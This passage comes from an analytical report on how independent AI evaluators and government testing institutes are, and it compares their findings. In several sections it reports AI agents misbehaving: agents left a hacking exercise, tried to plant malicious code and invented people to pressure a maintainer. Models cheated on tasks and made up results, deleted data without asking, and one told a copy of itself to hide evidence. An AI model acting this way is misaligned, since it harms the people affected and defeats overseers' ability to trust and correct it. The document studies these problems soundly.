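Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. METR has about 35 employees, by its own account to the press, while Anthropic has thousands.

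METR's funding is a further concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free access to their models, and Gyges values that access in the millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected Coefficient's grant to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

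The social ties are worth taking seriously, since even a brief engagement biased the forensic experts, and friendships last much longer. Still, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research "inadequate", which a thoroughly captured judge would have avoided. This shows METR is willing to criticise Anthropic's methods, but it has not yet had to tell Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, which would test a friendship much more.

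Recusal could help. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest, and an evaluator could extend this rule to close friends and former partners. But METR has only 35 employees and works in a small field, so it might then struggle to find six people to send. OpenAI has protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these do little about existing friendships.

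Auditors can check a sample instead of watching everything, so the staffing objection is weaker than it looks. The rechecks in Gujarat covered only a fifth of the readings. But sampling works only if the evaluator chooses the sample. METR can set its own priorities in its first assessment at OpenAI, but only within one training run.

Gyges ranks Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's access last among the objections, but it probably belongs first. Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners. The law puts those examiners in the bank, so the bank can't remove them when it dislikes their conclusions, as Anthropic could with METR's team.

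Public funding is one proposed remedy. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help to fund embedded evaluators and secure their access and independence, EconoTimes reports. Public money could replace the free computing and the donations from those with indirect stakes in AI companies. METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, might be able to pay for the computing itself. But with funding alone, the company would still control access, so evaluators would also need a legal right of access that it could not withdraw. Neither change would address social ties.

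### Whether access produces good evidence

An evaluator can have access and complete independence and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has made the related points that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. A weaker model can also outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better, so two evaluators with identical access could reach opposite conclusions because they gave the model different tools.

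Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. At OpenAI it will test four:

1. Training did not encourage models to undermine their developer's control.
2. Demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

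A claim like the third is much easier to check than "the risk is very low", because a single clear case in the records would disprove it. The approach works less well for dangers that nobody thought to turn into a claim. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. That limit applies to every agreement in the table, since none is known to let an evaluator stop a release.

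Licensing is another way to improve the evidence. In the proposals that AI Frontiers reviews, the state sets the required safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify developers against them. Gillian Hadfield calls such systems "regulatory markets". A licence could require minimum skills, consistent methods and reports in a common format, which would address much of Solaiman's complaint. But it could not make up for missing science. Licensed auditors could not check whether a model recognises a test, for example, if nobody knew how to do so.

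### Developers who choose their own referees

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four evaluators. Both companies appear to have chosen well, but either could choose a less demanding evaluator next year.

Licensing would only partly prevent this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers. These developers could no longer opt out of outside review, but they would typically still select and pay their auditors. They could therefore replace a strict auditor with another licensed one, and auditors would know this when they wrote their reports.

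Some proposals also give developers a legal benefit for passing. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Under Connecticut's pilot, a certificate would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Developers have more reason to choose a lenient auditor when its certificate also reduces the damages they might have to pay.

Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. But it is a poor fit for the current evaluators because there are so few and they have different specialities. A lottery among OpenAI's four might send Goodfire's experts on model internals to review a biological weapons test. A more practical version would let a public body or an independent board committee choose from the qualified organisations, and prevent the developer from dismissing them early. Evaluators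 would then not need to please the developer to get the next job, but this would not protect against a chooser with its own interest in the result.

Compulsory liability insurance, the remedy AI Frontiers prefers, would let people who can't see the evidence infer an insurer's estimate of the risk from the premium. If an insurer charged about $10 million a year for $10 billion of cover, they could infer that it put the yearly chance of a full payout at no more than roughly one in a thousand. The insurer would be backing that estimate with its own capital, and it would not have to reveal any secrets.

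The weakness of insurance is that it pays only up to a limit, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than that. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but an insurer with a $10 billion limit expects to pay only $10 million. It has little reason to spend $50 million a year on a thorough investigation, even though the public would gain far more than that from a modest reduction in the risk. Its managers might also collect premiums for decades before learning that they had set them too low. Insurance should therefore work better for data breaches and other frequent losses than for the disasters that worry METR and Apollo. An insurer would still need somebody to inspect the company, and might end up hiring the same few evaluators.

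## Government institutes that test by agreement

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Neither needs an AI company's money or has a model to sell, so they avoid two of the pressures on internal safety teams and outside evaluators. But like METR, they can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. They also belong to governments that want more from AI companies than safety.

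### The British institute

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI, not to regulate companies.

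By May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced a San Francisco office, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. It lists a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. Its staff come from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff come from the security services, including a former interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

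The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with companies under voluntary agreements. According to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public software tools and details of how their safeguards work. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and it decides which dangers to test for. It runs its slower, expert-led tests only if the automated ones give worrying results. The developer decides when AISI gets a copy of a model, though ideally AISI would test it several times, including during training and after major updates, since connecting a model to a new tool can give it new abilities.

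Some of the results appear in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which follows the whole field over time. For example, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours from one model generation to the next, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. This is useful for a minister who wants to know whether safeguards are improving, but much less useful for a hospital choosing between two particular models.

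### The American centre

The American institute also dates from November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and would focus on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help protect American companies, including those whose models it tests, from burdensome regulation by other countries.

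CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed.

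CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a few of them, including some on Chinese models. It has good reasons to keep some results private, since a report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets and a report on a weak safeguard could help attackers. But someone choosing an American model usually can't tell whether CAISI found nothing wrong, found a problem that the company fixed, found one that the company didn't fix, or never tested the model.

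Dye's theory predicts that bad news will stay hidden in this situation. Even without publishing results, CAISI could help by listing which models it has tested, when, and for which dangers.

### A public body publishes an awkward result

AISI has had to report a serious accident of its own. In late July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, AI agents had gone beyond the exercise and taken 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

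In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

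AISI also described its own mistakes. It had left the agents connected to the open internet, with the companies' filters against misuse switched off, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The behaviour went unnoticed for three days. In some runs, errors in AISI's instructions led the agent to treat going outside the exercise as the only way to succeed. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

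AISI deserves some credit for disclosing the faulty instructions and the lack of monitoring, since nobody outside could have known about them. It did so within a week, while OpenAI took up to 11 months to disclose some of its incidents. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. Other details of the accident might have come out anyway, because the agent had argued in public with the people who ran the software project. AISI also presented the accident rather generously as the kind of behaviour that it "exists to uncover", although a general security alarm had caught it, not the evaluation.

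The report embarrassed AISI and two companies whose cooperation AISI needs, so it is reasonable evidence that AISI reports a large share of its bad findings. It is weaker evidence of how often AISI reports bad test results that have no outside victim.

AISI has also disagreed with Anthropic about what the incident means. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagreed over whether the newer models had improved through training or had recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

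### Access that others can withdraw

About five weeks after AISI published its report, news broke that Anthropic had not given the institute the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

Limits on access outside the US explain this better than punishment for the report does. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National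 Cyber Director. A senior official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico story, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that companies could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models it lasted at least 32 days, because the news about Mythos 5.1 was out by 9 September.

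A foreign government took away AISI's access, whereas theories of capture mostly describe a company that offers or withholds favours. AISI had no legal way to regain it. The American argument had some basis, since a model that can find weaknesses in government systems is dangerous to share. But anyone who relied on AISI for a second opinion could no longer get one from it.

Suppose AISI detects and reports 80 per cent of the dangerous models it tests. If companies hold back three models in ten at random, the public learns of only 56 of every 100 dangerous models. That number falls further if companies tend to hold back the most capable models, as happened in September.

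When an institute discloses that it could not test a model, readers can at least take that into account. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. AISI could make such disclosures routine by publishing a list of the models it asked to test but did not receive.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not need permission to test models whose weights are public. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Such tests will continue even if every company stops cooperating, but they come after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

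### Shared staff and shared research

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them learned at the companies that build such models. A government institute that refused to hire them would be more independent but would miss more problems. Former employees may also be tougher testers, because they know which parts of a safety report their old colleagues tend to rush.

A researcher who plans to spend two years at AISI and then apply to Google DeepMind has a reason not to make enemies at the company. This is true even though AISI pays less than the private sector, so people who join it probably aren't motivated mainly by money. Nobody has shown that career plans like this have softened any of AISI's findings, and Agrell and Gautier consider the evidence for such effects weak in other industries too. The experiment with forensic experts is more worrying, because a much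 weaker connection to one side was enough to bias them.

AISI is better placed than METR to deal with the problem. It has more than 100 technical staff, so it could stop people from testing a former employer's models for a couple of years and still have enough testers. It could also require recruits to sell any shares in AI companies.

Joint research creates a different conflict. When AISI helps a company strengthen a safeguard, the public gets a safer product. But if the same people later test that safeguard, they are partly judging their own work. Suppose an AISI team spends six months helping to design a filter for dangerous biology questions. If the filter fails, the team has to report its own failure along with the company's. Assigning the test to people who did not work on the filter would mostly solve this.

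A subtler danger is soft capture, as in Swedish electricity regulation. An institute with a short deadline may rely too heavily on the results a helpful company gives it. AISI has some protection because it wrote its own testing software, Inspect, which outside evaluators and other countries' institutes now also use.

### Governments that promote, buy and fight over AI

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New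 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that some security experts objected that the export controls left defenders at a disadvantage. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. However, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

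The American government has shown that it can stop a release, which CAISI cannot do. But the government has not explained how it decides. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described growing concern about the secrecy of the testing framework. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

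Without published criteria, people outside the government can't learn much from its decisions. A customer deciding whether to trust Claude can't tell whether Anthropic's models came back on 1 July because the company had made them safer, because officials had decided the danger was smaller than they had feared, or because the two sides had struck a bargain.

Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a developer that gives it a model without safeguards is showing the model's most alarming abilities to the department that can take the product off the market. This may make companies more careful about safety but less frank with the testers.

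The government is also a customer, and it has had a serious dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

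There is no public evidence that the dispute has affected any of CAISI's tests, but it would still affect how people read them. Anthropic's supporters could blame the quarrel for a harsh report on one of the company's models, and critics could call a gentle report on a favoured military contractor a reward, even if CAISI's staff had done excellent work in both cases. The staff could protect their credibility by publishing their methods and thresholds before each test, so that readers could check whether every company had faced the same standard.

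The British government has mixed motives about AISI too, though they have caused much less trouble so far. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute's work would pave the way for wider use of advanced AI in Britain. Jade Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which helps AISI's findings reach the top of government quickly but leaves less distance between the testers and the politicians.

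Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a role for AISI that would make the conflict worse. They want it to help Britain's AI assurance firms, which test and certify AI systems, become trusted suppliers and win government work. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The firms need skilled people and common tools, and AISI has both. But AISI would then be promoting companies whose customers include the developers it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would need a deliberate political decision to widen AISI's role. Given the history of the Atomic Energy Commission, ministers would do better to give the job to another agency.

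### Europe's legal powers

The European Union's AI Act instead puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can carry out an evaluation when the documents don't show whether a company is following the rules, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert.

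If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself an offence. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

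| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | No routine testing before release |
| If a company refuses access | No legal remedy | No legal power of its own | Fine, for models covered by the Act |
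| What it publishes | A selection of results and regular reports on trends | A few of more than 40 evaluations | Little record so far |
| Power over releases | None | None, though its parent department has used export controls | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

These powers don't guarantee good evaluations. The AI Office needs the same scarce experts as everyone else, and a resentful developer can obey the law without volunteering any information. The Act doesn't require approval before a release, so the office's strongest measures may come too late for a model whose weights are public. The Commission also wants Europe to build a successful AI industry, so it isn't neutral either. Still, a company cannot end the AI Office's access by declining to renew an agreement.

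### The British debate over statutory testing

In 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI, proposed giving AISI similar powers by turning it into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. The group said the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the question in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises AISI's work and identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. These include having no legal right to test models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to halt a release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when AISI's assessment differs from its own. It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which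 risks society should accept.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham's caution is partly justified, because American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. Britain could require companies to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain. But if such a law had existed in September, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have released their models there without either breaking it or defying the White House, so they would probably have delayed their British releases. The delay would have cost them some sales and given them a reason to press Washington for a quick answer, but AISI would still have had to wait for the models.

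The government would also have to choose between giving AISI a right of access and making it the regulator. If AISI could fine companies, their engineers would probably bring lawyers to every meeting. Britain's air accident investigators avoid this problem because they can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone. AISI could work the same way, with a minister or a separate regulator deciding whether to stop a release. The public would then know that AISI had seen the model, and whom to blame if the government ignored its advice.

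### What voluntary access has bought

The best defence of the voluntary approach is that it worked quickly. AISI published its first test results within about six months of its creation, and by October 2024 it had tested several models before their release. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If Britain had waited for a law, AISI would have missed more than two years of practice while the models changed greatly.

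Voluntary cooperation has also given AISI information and access that would be hard to compel. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it can't easily make an engineer mention that a particular filter is fragile. Companies let AISI switch off their filters because they regard it as a trusted partner. In return, they get free testing by skilled people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public.

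Much of this record comes from work in which the developer and the institute wanted the same thing. OpenAI gains when AISI finds a jailbreak that criminals would otherwise have found. It would gain much less from hearing that a profitable model should stay off the market, and the value of voluntary access in that case is still largely unknown.

In the United States, cooperation with CAISI has also become less voluntary since June. A company that has watched the government pull a competitor's models may cooperate out of fear, so its cooperation is weak evidence of trust. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

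A legal right of access can coexist with existing cooperation. Bank examiners have such a right and still get most of what they need by asking. If Britain gave AISI the same right, companies could still share tools and advice voluntarily, and AISI would have less reason to worry about losing access when it published something the companies disliked.

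## When several bodies judge the same model

Companies, government institutes and nonprofit evaluators sometimes test the same model. If testers' interests bias their verdicts, the developer's own testers should usually report the most reassuring results. The available comparisons do not show such a simple pattern. These organizations seldom test the same version of a model in the same way, so most of the differences in their results have several possible causes.

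In an early attempt in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for invented facts, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Both companies published praise as well as criticism, but each had a reason to be polite because it knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. They do not appear to have published a second round.

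### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic's own researchers made the largest claims about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the company held back in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a large improvement in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. They also reported thousands of serious new flaws, but over 99 per cent of what the model had found was still unrepaired, so the researchers could not publish the details and readers had to take most of this evidence on trust.

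AISI had early access to the model and published the results of its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. AISI would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

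The research group Epoch AI relied on public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 sets of test scores, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, into one index. The index puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In May 2026, 21 major organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

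All three judges thought Mythos Preview was a big advance, and Anthropic made the strongest claims. A commercial motive could explain this, but Anthropic had seen thousands of flaws that the others had not, so it may have had better evidence.

The three verdicts also overlap. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's scores, along with scores that Anthropic and OpenAI measured themselves. If AISI's tests overstated the model's ability, Epoch AI's estimate would be too high as well.

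AISI later received a newer version under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which the older version had never completed, in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as three against six about one time in four, but the result on the second network also suggests that the newer version is more capable. Epoch AI thinks that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview. Two honest judges could easily have disagreed about Mythos Preview without noticing that they had tested different versions.

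### DeepSeek, as judged in Washington and Shanghai

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its own tests of DeepSeek models two months earlier. DeepSeek's weights were public, so neither body needed the company's permission. Both had reasons to favour their own country. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The Chinese state backs the laboratory.

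They agreed that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Shanghai's biology tests had also found weaker refusals in every Chinese model than in any American proprietary one. This is probably the most persuasive agreement in any of these cases, because the Shanghai testers were reporting a weakness in their own country's models.

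The Shanghai and CAISI evaluations seemed to disagree about hacking, and each result favoured the evaluator's own country. DeepSeek-R1 solved more puzzles than any other model in Shanghai's run of CyBench. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

How and when the two bodies tested could account for the whole difference, without any national bias. CAISI's comparison included GPT-5, which OpenAI released after Shanghai had finished testing. Shanghai had also left the American proprietary models' safeguards on and cut long attempts short.

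The choice of questions is more suspicious, because a judge can avoid an awkward result by not testing for it, without misreporting anything. CAISI measured how often models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones. Shanghai's seven risk areas did not include this.

### Who cheats, and how often

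Cheating on a task, also called reward hacking, means getting the reward without doing the work, for example by finding the file that contains the answers. Developers, AISI and private testers have all tried to measure it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results when OpenAI's staff used it. To compare it with GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real internal coding sessions, had each model produce the next step, and had an AI monitor grade the results. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, though OpenAI describes the overall rates as low.

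AISI also used an AI monitor, but to look for cheating in its own hacking tests. Every model it checked tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of 20 models on cheating. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios involving ordinary office and software work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

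The table combines figures from Gray Swan with the AISI results in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The tracker's scores for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | AISI, hacking tests | Gray Swan, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
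| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 62.8% |

Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's tests but more in Gray Swan's. The two bodies tested different models on different tasks, so this does not show that either judge is wrong. In September AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the best score on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the problem,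 or the two tests may measure different behaviours.

Small changes in a test can have large effects on the result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33 per cent of AI agents cheated at the outset when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A single cheating rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the set-up.

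Even one institute's data can support opposite rankings. In its system card, OpenAI reports that AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, down from 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. In the figures AISI published later that month, Sol's rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI published first, so it did not necessarily quote selectively. AISI revised its monitor several times, and it could read the full reasoning of Sol but not of GPT-5.5, which may have made Sol's cheating easier to spot. The gaps are also small enough that chance could explain either ordering if AISI ran both models about as often as GPT-5.4, which it tested in 475 runs.

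Gray Swan scores competing companies' models on a single scale, which no company's system card does. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be noise. The order at the top is much less certain, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8 per cent.

Gray Swan also has connections to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI committee that can delay a release, and an OpenAI model came first. The tracker's change log for 2 December includes a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, and Meta builds models too. Nothing suggests that either connection affected the scores. However, Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check for favouritism. It could let AISI or a university rerun a random sample of the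 scenarios in confidence.

### METR and OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a safety questionnaire. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can finish 50% of the time.

The model cheated so much that the measurement broke down. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

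| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had measured itself and shared.

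OpenAI summarised METR's findings fairly in several respects. It reported the unusual rate of cheating and said that METR did not trust the result. But the summary left out all three estimates, which would have shown readers how inconclusive the test was.

The two also explained the behaviour differently. OpenAI suggested that it might reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. METR described a tendency to cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and noted that in OpenAI's own incident reports, the model had tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. Persistence is a good explanation for why a model would dig out a hidden answer, but not for why it would try to hide evidence. OpenAI did disclose the problem, though. Its system card describes a case in which the model wrote that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not.

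OpenAI said the model was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said only that the model did not meet the Critical threshold, which is much higher. METR's claim was therefore weaker, though a reader could easily mistake it for confirmation of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

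### When the model knows it is a test

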